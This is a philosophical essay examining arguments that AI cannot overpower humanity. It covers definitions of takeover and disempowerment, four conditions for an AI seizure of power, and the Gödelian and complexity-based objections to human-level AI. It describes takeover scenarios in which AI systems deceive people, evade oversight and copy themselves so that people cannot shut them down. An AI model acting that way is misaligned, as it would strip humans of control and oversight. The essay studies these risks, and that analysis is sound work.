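# Arguments that advanced AI cannot overpower humanity, and what it would take to prove them

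## What it means to say that AI cannot overpower humanity

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines built to do things for which people use their minds and to the field that builds them. Almost from the beginning, some of the field's founders worried that the machines might escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, traces the worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener.

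Many philosophers, computer scientists and industry leaders think the worry that AI will overpower humanity is mistaken, and some hold that it *cannot* do so. Some say that no machine could be intelligent enough. Others say that machines have no will to dominate, that intelligence does not turn into power, or that machines would always depend on people to keep them running. Professional standing does not settle the question, because leading researchers disagree. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) reports in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that Yann LeCun, one of three winners of the 2018 Turing Award in computer science, called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while the other two, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take the threat seriously.

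People who say "AI could never take over" are ruling out quite different things, and how good their reasons are depends on which one they mean.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AI differ over whether a machine must think or only act, and over whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* says most engineers are content with a modest definition, in which a machine takes in information about its surroundings and turns it into action. This definition doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to want anything, so an argument about what AI could do to people must also hold for machines that don't.

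Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals human intelligence in all areas, unlike a program that only plays chess. Superintelligence, the subject of philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that title, is AI far above human ability in nearly every field. Good gave a short argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence, which the philosopher David Chalmers later refined. In this argument, people will build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine will build a better one, and the better one will build one that is far better still, though each step can be disputed.

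Bales defines AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. This excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the usual scenario, in which AI systems come to outsmart people and many of them pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The systems then disempower the people trying to control them, perhaps after making so many copies of themselves that people can no longer easily shut them down.

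### What people would lose

Bales complains that much of the writing on takeover argues that AI systems might gain vast power but neglects whether people would lose theirs. The answer depends on what power means. Philosophers distinguish *power over* someone, roughly the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do, from *power to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can gain *power to* without others losing, as when a researcher grows rich by finding a cure for cancer and the patients gain as well.

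The main reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as resources and continued operation, are useful for many different goals. This thesis is about the "power to" achieve goals, so showing that people lose power when AI gains it requires a separate argument. Bales distinguishes three losses that such an argument might establish.

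Domination means AI systems holding illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but nobody thinks this disempowers the players as long as they consent and the coach acts for their good. By contrast, an AI system would hold illegitimate power if it forced people to labour for its own ends, or kept them under guard so that nobody could switch it off or build a rival.

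Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build flourishing lives for themselves. This can happen without an AI giving anyone orders. A system that gathered all the land, energy and machinery it could get might leave people without what they need to live.

Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a decent society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build their own civilisation there. Nobody goes hungry or takes orders, but humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales concedes that some people would not call this disempowerment.

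An argument that rules out one of these losses may not rule out another. An AI system would have reason to rule people if their labour were useful to it or their resistance dangerous. Bales points out that this holds only in a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not control people, and a vastly stronger one would have little use for their work and face little danger from their resistance. Even if a very advanced system would never dominate anyone, it could still incapacitate people by taking the resources they depend on, whether or not they were useful or dangerous to it.

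The risk of disempowerment also depends heavily on whether AI systems have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which extend over long times and large scales. A system built to make money without limit might have a use for a galaxy's resources, while one built to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would not. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether future systems will have such goals. He judges the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

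Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, sets a lower bar for domination. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1970 that once computers had control, people might with luck end up as their pets. He takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit the idea that one party dominates another if it has the *capacity* to interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices, even if it never does. A dog with a kind owner can roam the house only as long as the owner allows it. People living beside a benevolent superintelligence would be unfree in the same way, because it could harm them if its inclinations changed. Sparrow argues that a machine that could not act against human interests would preserve their freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

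If Sparrow is right, arguments that machines would never want to rule show only that machines would treat people kindly while still having the power to dominate them. Bales thinks it fairly clear that very powerful AI systems would dominate people in this sense, even if they never used their power, so he focuses on domination that machines actually exercise. He also allows that a reader may deny that unused power disempowers anyone. Instead of having to show that machines could never have such power, that reader would need to defend only the weaker claim that they would never use it.

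### "Cannot", "will not" and "is unlikely to"

People use "cannot" in at least three senses. Something is logically impossible if supposing that it happens leads to a contradiction, so no amount of money or ingenuity could bring it about. For example, computer scientists rank abstract machines by what they can compute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a known result that a machine at one level cannot create a machine at a higher one. A linear-bounded automaton, whose memory can grow only in proportion to its input, cannot create a Turing machine, whose memory has no limit.

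Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature exclude it, and practically impossible if nobody could bring it about with the means available. The two are easily confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing once held that it was physically impossible to build a machine with the power of his "universal" machine, an abstract model of a programmable computer. He joked that it would have to be the size of Big Ben. The obstacle was the engineering of the time, and people now carry such machines in their pockets, limits of memory aside. The same entry, which predates current language models, contains the remark that the most articulate computers still cannot meaningfully debate a sharp toddler. That was a fair description of the machines of the time, but it would have been a bad premise about all machines.

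Saying that AI will not overpower humanity leaves open whether it could. A machine may be able to seize power but not inclined to, or people may decide never to build it. Saying that AI is unlikely to overpower humanity gives the event a rough, low probability, which people may reasonably ignore or guard against, depending on the stakes. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk, but that guess does not support the claim that AI cannot overpower humanity.

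### Why the claim is hard to support

An impossibility claim is a claim that no system in a stated class could overpower humanity under any of the stated conditions. The class might be all computers that could ever exist, all programs trained the way today's language models are, or a single trained model. One possible counterexample is enough to make the claim false, and anyone trying to prove it needs to be careful about the order of "every" and "some".

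A counterexample to the claim that AI cannot overpower humanity can be hypothetical. A description free of contradiction is enough to refute a claim of logical impossibility. Refuting a claim of physical impossibility requires a design that breaks no law of nature, and refuting a claim of practical impossibility requires one that somebody could build and run with resources within reach. Showing that takeover is possible requires much less than showing that it is impossible, since one route is enough. However, the mere possibility of takeover gives very little guidance on how worried to be.

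Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the burden of proof on the sceptics. They ask how humanity might survive AI and find four main ways:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying people;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals are dangerous.

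Some argue that stories of AI destroying humanity look speculative, but that survival stories do too once written out. Among the survival stories, only a scientific barrier would mean that AI strictly cannot overpower humanity. A ban or harmless goals would mean that it will not, and detection protects people as long as the detectors miss nothing important. It is fair to shift the burden of proof to someone who rules the danger out. It is less fair to demand a survival story from someone who says merely that nobody has shown takeover to be likely, because that person has made no claim about what must happen.

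A sceptic can make the claim easier to prove by narrowing the class of AI systems it covers, but the claim is then less reassuring. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities they would need to escape human control. It also noted that the length of task AI agents could work on by themselves had doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. Even if the judgement about those systems was correct, it may give little reassurance about later ones.

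### Four conditions for a seizure of power

Nobody can check every possible route to takeover individually. A more promising method is to find a condition that every route requires and show that it can never be met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors behind a loss of control: capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. People would presumably resist, so a fourth condition is that their resistance fails.

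*Sufficient capability.* The machine, or several machines together, must have the abilities needed to seize power. These may include long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, and copying a system onto new hardware. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no consensus on which capabilities are necessary, which skills compose them, or at what thresholds they become dangerous. This makes it hard to justify raising an alarm over a particular model. It is even harder to prove that machines can never be capable enough, because that requires knowing how much capability is enough.

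AI may also be able to overpower humanity without being superintelligent, and perhaps without being AGI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that systems of roughly human intelligence could threaten humanity. Bales raises the possibility that many specialised systems, each better than people at something different, could cooperate to seize power. A proof that no single machine can match a human being in every domain would not rule that out.

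To overpower humanity, an AI system would need both the capability and the propensity to use it to take control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in current models, treats these as separate requirements. The propensity might come from goals that the system acquired in training against its developers' intentions. It might also come from a person who, out of malice or conviction, builds or instructs the system to undermine human control. An argument that machines have no drives of their own does not rule out this second case.

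Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that cognitive ability does not by itself confer physical, economic or political power. The risk from a model also depends on its means to act on the world, so the same model can pose very different risks in an isolated test environment and in a setting where it runs software and contributes to important decisions. They add that even a system that produces only text has some influence if people act on its advice.

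*Failure of the human response.* People must fail both to prevent the seizure and to notice and stop it in time. The response includes restrictions in place before anything went wrong and whatever people do afterwards.

The conditions depend on one another. A system that controls the banks needs less capability than one with no outside access, so how much capability is "sufficient" depends on how much access people have granted and how closely they watch. An argument against one condition must therefore hold whatever the state of the other three, or say which state it assumes. It must also cover every route by which AI could overpower humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki observe, about a broader set of dangers, that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway but leaves the alternatives to be examined. An impossibility argument needs to rule out only one of the four conditions,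 but it must show that the condition can never be met, not just that it has not been met so far.

The main arguments differ in which condition for takeover they deny. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can equal the human mind, and an argument against takeover on that basis denies capability. Landgrebe and Smith also deny capability, arguing from complexity that AGI is impossible. Bales cites William Rapaport's reply that their results show only what is possible with current techniques, which puts the sense of "cannot" in dispute. The philosopher John Searle denies the power-seeking, or at least the malicious kind, because he holds that malice requires consciousness and that computers have none. Others grant that AI could have the intelligence but deny that this would give it the means to act. Those who point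 to the off switch, and to the machines' need for electricity and repair, deny that the human response could fail. People who dismiss takeover as science fiction often name no condition and object instead that the scenario does not deserve examination.

All of these positions concern AI seizing power. People could also lose control by gradually handing it over, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts with sudden takeover. A proof that machines can never seize power would not rule out this gradual loss.

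## The case from logic that machines cannot surpass their makers

One way to argue that no machine could be capable enough to overpower humanity is to look for a mathematical limit on what machines can do. Such a limit would hold for every computer anyone could build, however much money and electricity went into it, so it would justify "cannot" in the strictest sense. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose thought they had found one in a theorem about arithmetic, which they took to show that the human mind is not a machine. Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thinks he has found another in the theory of computation.

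### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. Anyone can check a proof in such a system line by line without understanding what it is about. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth.

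His proof constructs a formula that means "this system has no proof of this formula". If the system proved the formula, it could also prove that such a proof exists. That is the formula's opposite, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of the formula, which is what the formula means, so the formula is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about minds. He takes a machine to have finitely many parts, and so finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. A person could in principle write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. Every statement that the machine can produce as true would then correspond to a theorem of that system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can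 see that the formula is true. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the person is not that machine. Because the same reasoning applies to any machine that anyone proposes, Lucas concludes that the person is not a machine.

Lucas argues that giving the machine the missing formula as an extra axiom only produces a different machine, which has a Gödel formula of its own. He says the same of a machine that endlessly adds such formulas itself, because the procedure for adding them must have a finite description, and Gödel's method applies to the enlarged system too. He argues that a randomising device doesn't help either. If the device may choose only among valid steps, the machine still cannot prove the formula, and if it may choose anything at all, the machine is no longer a convincing imitation of intelligence.

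Penrose defended Lucas in two books and later condensed his case into a short argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Suppose a system F captures every reliable method of mathematical proof open to people, and F is sound, meaning it proves only truths. A mathematician can then reason as follows. If I am F, then the larger system F′, formed by adding the statement "I am F" to F, is also sound. The Gödel formula of F′ must therefore be true, although F′ cannot prove it. But I have just worked out that the formula is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ should be able to prove everything I can work out from that assumption. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

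The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if an argument of this kind succeeds, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

The main reply to Lucas is that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true. A machine with ordinary arithmetic can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To conclude that the formula itself is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A person who was in fact a machine could therefore prove the conditional statement about their own system but, like any other such machine, could not prove the formula.

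A mathematician may feel sure that a short list of familiar axioms contains no contradiction, but the argument is about a system that captures everything a human mind can prove. Nobody has written such a system down, and if somebody did, it might be far too complicated for anyone to be sure that it contains no contradiction.

Lucas anticipated this objection, discussing the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that people are machines, but inconsistent ones, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. Lucas answers that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, whereas people reject most statements and give up a belief when they find that it leads to a contradiction. He adds that people may reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, since otherwise they would have to give up thinking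 altogether.

People have good reason to trust human reasoning on the whole, and to assume their own consistency, because thought would otherwise be pointless. But that is not the same as knowing they are consistent. Lucas himself recalls that the everyday notion of a set seemed safe until it turned out to be inconsistent, and he admits that arithmetic could conceivably turn out the same way. An engineer could also build a machine that acts on the assumption that it is consistent. Penrose's version has a similar weakness, because it requires a mathematician to be entitled to treat all of their own methods as sound.

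Even people who like the conclusion have rejected the reasoning. In *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, a Mind Matters News podcast interview, Bringsjord calls Penrose fundamentally right about the human mind but says that his reasoning "is poor and fails". *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the affirmative side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, argues that only a mathematical argument could prove that thinking is beyond computers, because whether a machine can compute something is a mathematical question. No such argument, it says, has won the general acceptance that other proofs of this kind enjoy. Logic has therefore not ruled out machines that match human intelligence, though this doesn't establish that they will exist.

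### The same as a mind, or better than one

Even if the reply fails and Lucas is right, it doesn't follow that people are safe from machines, because he set out to prove something else. Looking back, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, says that he meant to show that minds are not Turing machines. In the original paper he considers Turing's objection that spotting one machine's Gödel formula is only a petty triumph, since people make mistakes too and nobody can outdo all machines at once. Lucas replies that the dispute is over whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He readily accepts that machines surpass people in some respects, and he calls the question that defeats them rather trivial. Such a difference is enough to show that minds and machines are not identical, but not which of them would win a conflict.

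Lucas's definition of a machine makes his argument even less reassuring. He allows that, as Turing suggested, machines above a certain level of complexity might behave quite differently from simple ones. If somebody built a system so complicated that its behaviour no longer followed from the workings of its parts, and it answered the Gödel question correctly, Lucas would say that its builders had created a mind, which would no longer count as a machine in his sense. An artefact that overpowers humanity would be just as dangerous if philosophers classed it as a mind.

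### Bringsjord's hierarchy

Bringsjord's argument comes closer to the worry about takeover, because it denies that machines could build their way up to superintelligence. Its target is the argument that Good proposed and Chalmers refined. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for machines at the human level, "AI+" for machines above it, and "AI++" for machines as far above the smartest people as people are above mice. The argument then runs:

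1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers expects the first step within centuries and each later one within decades, unless a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest prevents it. He bases the first premise mainly on the prospect of emulating a brain and, to a lesser extent, on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. He bases the second on the idea that people can extend the methods they use to build AI. For the third, he assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

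The third premise is open to doubt. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each improvement might be smaller than the one before. If the first gain were 10 units and each later gain were half the previous one, the total would never exceed 20. Chalmers replies that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each gain, but he accepts that one can question whether real machines would keep achieving it. If McDermott is right, machine intelligence could have a ceiling, but his objection gives no reason to expect that ceiling at the human level.

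Bringsjord's objection is meant to be stronger. It relies on the ranking of abstract machines in which linear-bounded automata stand below Turing machines. At the bottom are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A finite automaton can tell whether a string of letters contains an even number of a's, since it only has to track "even" or "odd". But it cannot check strings of every length for equal numbers of a's and b's, because the difference between the two counts can outgrow any fixed memory. A linear-bounded automaton can, because its memory grows with the length of the string. At the top are hypothetical machines that can solve problems no Turing machine can, for instance by completing infinitely many steps.

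Bringsjord builds on the result that no machine can create another at a higher level than its own. Without it, he told Mind Matters News, theorems about the limits of a class would be meaningless, because a machine could escape its limits by building a smarter helper. Computers belong to a known class, and so do any computers they design. He concludes that the runaway growth Good imagined is "a mathematical impossibility".

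In one of the two arguments Chalmers finds here, ordinary AI is at the level of Turing machines, so it can never create anything above that level, including AI++. The most damaging reply is that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If people are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that level. Every physical computer has a finite memory, so a pocket calculator and the largest data centre are both, strictly speaking, finite automata. They belong to the same class, the lowest in the hierarchy, despite enormous differences in speed, memory and skill.

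The theorem also covers only part of what "create" means, namely what a machine can produce from its own computing and its digital inputs and outputs. Chalmers points out that a machine able to observe and manipulate the physical world might set off natural processes that assemble something more powerful. A simple factory controller with a few hundred states can direct the assembly of computers far more capable than itself if it has the parts and a suitable program.

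The other argument places people *above* Turing machines and AI at the Turing level, so that machines could never match their makers. This requires evidence that human thinking goes beyond what any Turing machine can do. Chalmers says that Bringsjord has relied on Gödelian arguments for this elsewhere, and thinks that such arguments fail. Bringsjord told Mind Matters News that he had tried to repair the Lucas–Penrose reasoning in a paper. He also argues that mathematicians reason about infinite sets, whereas an algorithm is finite. But a proof about an infinite set is a finite text, and a computer can check it. If human brains did exceed Turing machines, they would do so through some natural process, which engineers might one day use in a machine.

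### Speed, and a chess player that beats its designer

Bringsjord thinks that if machines cannot climb the hierarchy, believers in superintelligence can appeal only to speed, which is not intelligence. He told Mind Matters News that nobody knows how fast Aristotle worked, and that nobody thinks less of Proust for taking a long time over a sentence.

This is a fair point about the quality of a novel. In a struggle for power, however, opponents act while one is still thinking. A machine that needed an hour for a plan that takes a human staff a month would have an advantage even if the two plans were equally good. Bringsjord has granted that a superintelligence that is merely faster and better informed is a coherent idea, and may even be likely. He imagines machines that break through every privacy restriction, exploit all the digital information on the planet and stop crimes before they happen.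 He objects that nothing fundamentally new would be going on in them. He may be right, but a machine that could read everyone's correspondence and act on it would worry people whether or not it belonged to a new computational class.

In 1952, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He thought it could, despite the objection that the machine contains only what the designer put into it. A designer can build a machine that generates moves at random and keeps those that lead to wins, much as natural selection preserves useful variations. The machine's skill then comes from the results of play, and it can exceed the designer's own knowledge of chess.

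Chess and Go programs have since borne Ashby out. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players. Bringsjord denies that either program was creative. He told Mind Matters News that when Deep Blue had trouble protecting its king, its engineers consulted a chess master and added what was missing. On this account, Deep Blue was less independent of its makers than Ashby's imagined machine. It still beat a man none of its engineers could have beaten, though it belonged to no higher class of machine than its weakest predecessors.

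Deep Blue could outplay its designers only at standard chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that children with no expertise in chess would have trounced it at a new variant of the game. Surpassing a designer at one task is much less than surpassing people at everything that seizing power might require. But Deep Blue was narrow because of how its engineers built it, and no theorem about classes of machines implies that every program must be narrow in the same way.

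### Mathematics by machine in 2026

Bringsjord has also appealed to observation. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord argue that people who expect machine intelligence to race past human intelligence hold that belief on faith, with neither proof nor perceptual evidence. They say that a sharp toddler can easily outdo any computer in conversation, and they count this as evidence against such a future. In the Mind Matters News interview, from the time of the language model GPT-3, Bringsjord predicted that no machine would do genuinely creative work at the frontiers of mathematics and logic. He challenged his opponents to produce an AI that makes meaningful contributions alongside mathematicians.

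Evidence of this kind has already changed. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 problems are at research level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best system scored about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI (2026) published the corrected set in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* after an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections on that scale are a reason to treat the early scores with caution, but they can hardly explain a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100.

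These problems have known answers. In October 2026 OpenAI went further and released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). A Lean proof guarantees only that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement matches the manuscript's claim, and whether the result is new and worth having. This can take months for a single difficult paper.

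None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose. A proof that Lean accepts is by definition a proof within a formal system, so it does not show a machine going beyond its own system, which is the one thing they say machines cannot do. Bringsjord might not be persuaded either. His test for creativity requires a system to produce a remarkable work that nothing earlier anticipated, and its engineers must be unable to explain how it did so. He holds that engineers who know how they trained a system do understand it.

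The results suggest that machines can be good mathematicians without the ability to see that a Gödel formula is true. Many readers expected otherwise because they took this ability as a sign of mathematical insight in general, and that expectation made the Gödelian argument seem important. Most of what mathematicians prove can be put into standard formal systems, so if people have a special ability to step outside such systems, they rarely need it even in mathematics.

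A limit on what a machine can prove about arithmetic would protect people only if seizing power required proving a formula the machine cannot prove, or computing something no Turing machine can compute. Breaking into a network, persuading an official and copying a program to another server do not seem to require either. A strategist needs only a plan that is better than the opponent's and ready in time, not a method that is provably right in every case. An argument that machines could never be capable enough to seize power must therefore identify a practical ability they will always lack. Landgrebe and Smith look for one in the complexity of the human mind.

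## The case from complexity that human-level AI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think the mind is a kind of system that mathematics cannot capture. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), they conclude that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". The core argument of this second edition is the same as in the first, published in 2022. Saba (2022), in a review of the same title, calls it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI but doesn't accept the conclusion.

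The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that nobody could train a machine to behave like a person in a feasible amount of time.

### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument step by step. Slightly condensed, it runs:

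1. The human brain, which produces human intelligence, is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. So AGI is impossible.
6. So a machine more intelligent than people is impossible too, and machines will never rule the world.

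"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict using physics and logic. They count every engineered machine as a logic system, however complicated it is. A nuclear reactor is one until it gets out of control, when it becomes a complex system. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains the seven properties that they ascribe to complex systems:

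- *Evolution.* The system gains and loses parts, and the ways in which its parts interact can change.
- *Element-dependent interactions.* Different kinds of parts play different roles, as proteins do in a cell. In a simple Newtonian system, mass and velocity are enough to describe every interaction.
- *Force overlay.* Several of the basic physical forces act together.
- *Non-ergodicity.* Averaging over the system's possible states doesn't reveal the path it will take.
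- *Drivenness.* A supply of energy stops the system from settling into equilibrium.
- *Context-dependence.* The border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- *Chaos.* Small differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

Chaos is the simplest example of why better measurement may not improve forecasts much. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. An error of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole quantity in about 20 days, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a model of the brain would drift away from the real brain in this way, and that the other six properties make the problem worse because the equations would need to keep changing.

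The argument from complexity doesn't require a flawless model, at least officially. It requires one that is "adequate and synoptic", and *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes the definitions of both terms. A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or emulate its behaviour. An adequate model satisfies a stated set of requirements, and errors irrelevant to those requirements don't matter. How good the model has to be therefore depends on what the machine is supposed to do, and much of the dispute is about this.

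Landgrebe and Smith also offer a short deductive argument for the fourth step. Any model that runs on a computer is a process in a logic system, so they say it can only model a logic system. Simon answers that this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents, since a flat map can represent a mountain. He finds more substance in their long survey of the known kinds of mathematical model, where they argue case by case that none works for systems with all seven properties.

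### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics

A survey of known mathematics doesn't cover methods that might be discovered later. Rapaport thinks the book conflates the claim that nobody currently knows a method for modelling complex systems with the claim that there cannot be one. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, stronger claim, and give the halting problem as an example of this kind of impossibility. The problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed that no program can do this, because supposing that one could leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof about complex systems in the book.

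Instead, he finds the claim that the necessary mathematics would require a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled one out. He calls this an appeal to authority. Hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

The authors answer their critics on this point by appealing to physics. They say one of the field's major insights is that driven, non-ergodic systems with unstable sets of possible states can't be modelled mathematically. They attribute this limit to human biology, because people's mathematical abilities evolved to describe regularities and can't capture irregular processes. This might be true, but it is a claim about what human mathematicians can do, and the main evidence for it is that they haven't yet succeeded. A long record of failure by capable people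 is a good reason to expect more failure, perhaps for a long time, but it doesn't prove that success is impossible, as deriving a contradiction would.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison doesn't help their case, because a perpetual motion machine would break a law of nature and nobody has ever seen one, whereas physics evidently allows matter to be intelligent, since billions of brains exist. The obstacle must therefore lie in what people can build.

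Saba grants that no known mathematics describes the mind, but argues that people can build things they cannot model. His example is a program in the language Lisp that rewrites itself as it runs. No general method predicts what such programs will do, yet ordinary computers run them. If he is right, the third step fails, because the lack of a mathematical model of the mind would not show that human-level AI cannot be built.

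Some of Landgrebe and Smith's remarks support him. They describe designing deep neural networks as a kind of alchemy, in which engineers try different data and arrangements until something works. Answering other critics, they accept that a test of a machine need not be mathematical, and note that no mathematical model exists of how friction slows a car or aircraft tyre. Manufacturers still make good tyres because they can test them. Engineers might likewise arrive at an intelligent machine by testing many designs and selecting the best, without a theory of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith reply that no machine can reproduce evolution, because it is a complex process that nobody can model. That may be so, but engineers don't have to reproduce the history of life on Earth to search for useful designs.

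### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

I think most readers will find the second step the least secure. It assumes that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to copy the human system that has it. Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever means. It emulates the other if it also follows the same internal procedure. A calculator and a schoolchild may agree on every multiplication without sharing a step. Rapaport says most AI researchers want only simulation, and an AGI need only fall somewhere within the range of human ability. People vary a great deal, and there is no generic brain to copy.

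He also asks why the machine should have to be so reliable. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that perfection plays any part in their argument. They say that nobody can model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error, so nobody knows how to produce an emulation at *any* level of exactness. When Rapaport asks what turbulence has to do with cognition, they reply that blood flows turbulently in the brain's vessels and that the electric currents spreading through the brain also have features of turbulence. This shows that turbulence occurs in brains, but to rescue the second step they would also have to show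 that thinking depends on the details of that turbulence and that nothing without it could do the same job. Showing dependence in brains would not be enough, because aircraft fly without the feathers that birds depend on.

Simon makes a related point with hurricanes. Because hurricanes are chaotic, no model can reproduce a particular one perfectly or predict to the minute when it will make landfall, but models can generate new storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. It may likewise be impossible to build a lasting duplicate of a particular person's mind, which mind uploading would require. But an AGI only has to be a new system with human-level intelligence.

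Simon is less sure than the authors that some systems are too complex to approximate usefully. The motion of three bodies under gravity has no general exact solution, yet NASA has hit an asteroid seven million miles away and changed its course. He admits that this case is easier because the bodies stay the same and their number is fixed. He also admits that NASA can't forecast the weather a month ahead.

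Simon also considers an argument from Landgrebe and Smith's earlier work, which he calls the argument from coping. The argument is that people cope with a world full of complex systems, that a computer could do so only with adequate models of those systems, and that no such models exist. Simon replies that "cope" can mean two things. If it means doing as well as somebody who had adequate models, people don't cope, because they lose money in stock market crashes and drown in floods. If it means muddling through, flawed models may be enough for a computer too, and computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith respond that this argument isn't in their book, and they agree that it has the flaw Simon describes. The book's case therefore depends on the claim about emulation.

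### Language models and the number of possible conversations

The first edition came out in the same week as ChatGPT. In the second, Landgrebe and Smith apply their arguments to large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict how a text continues, and they still conclude that human-level AI is impossible. In their view, ChatGPT computes the most likely sequence of symbols and understands neither the question nor the answer. They class it as narrow AI, like a chess program, because it can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material. That material is finite, but it is so large that the model looks general.

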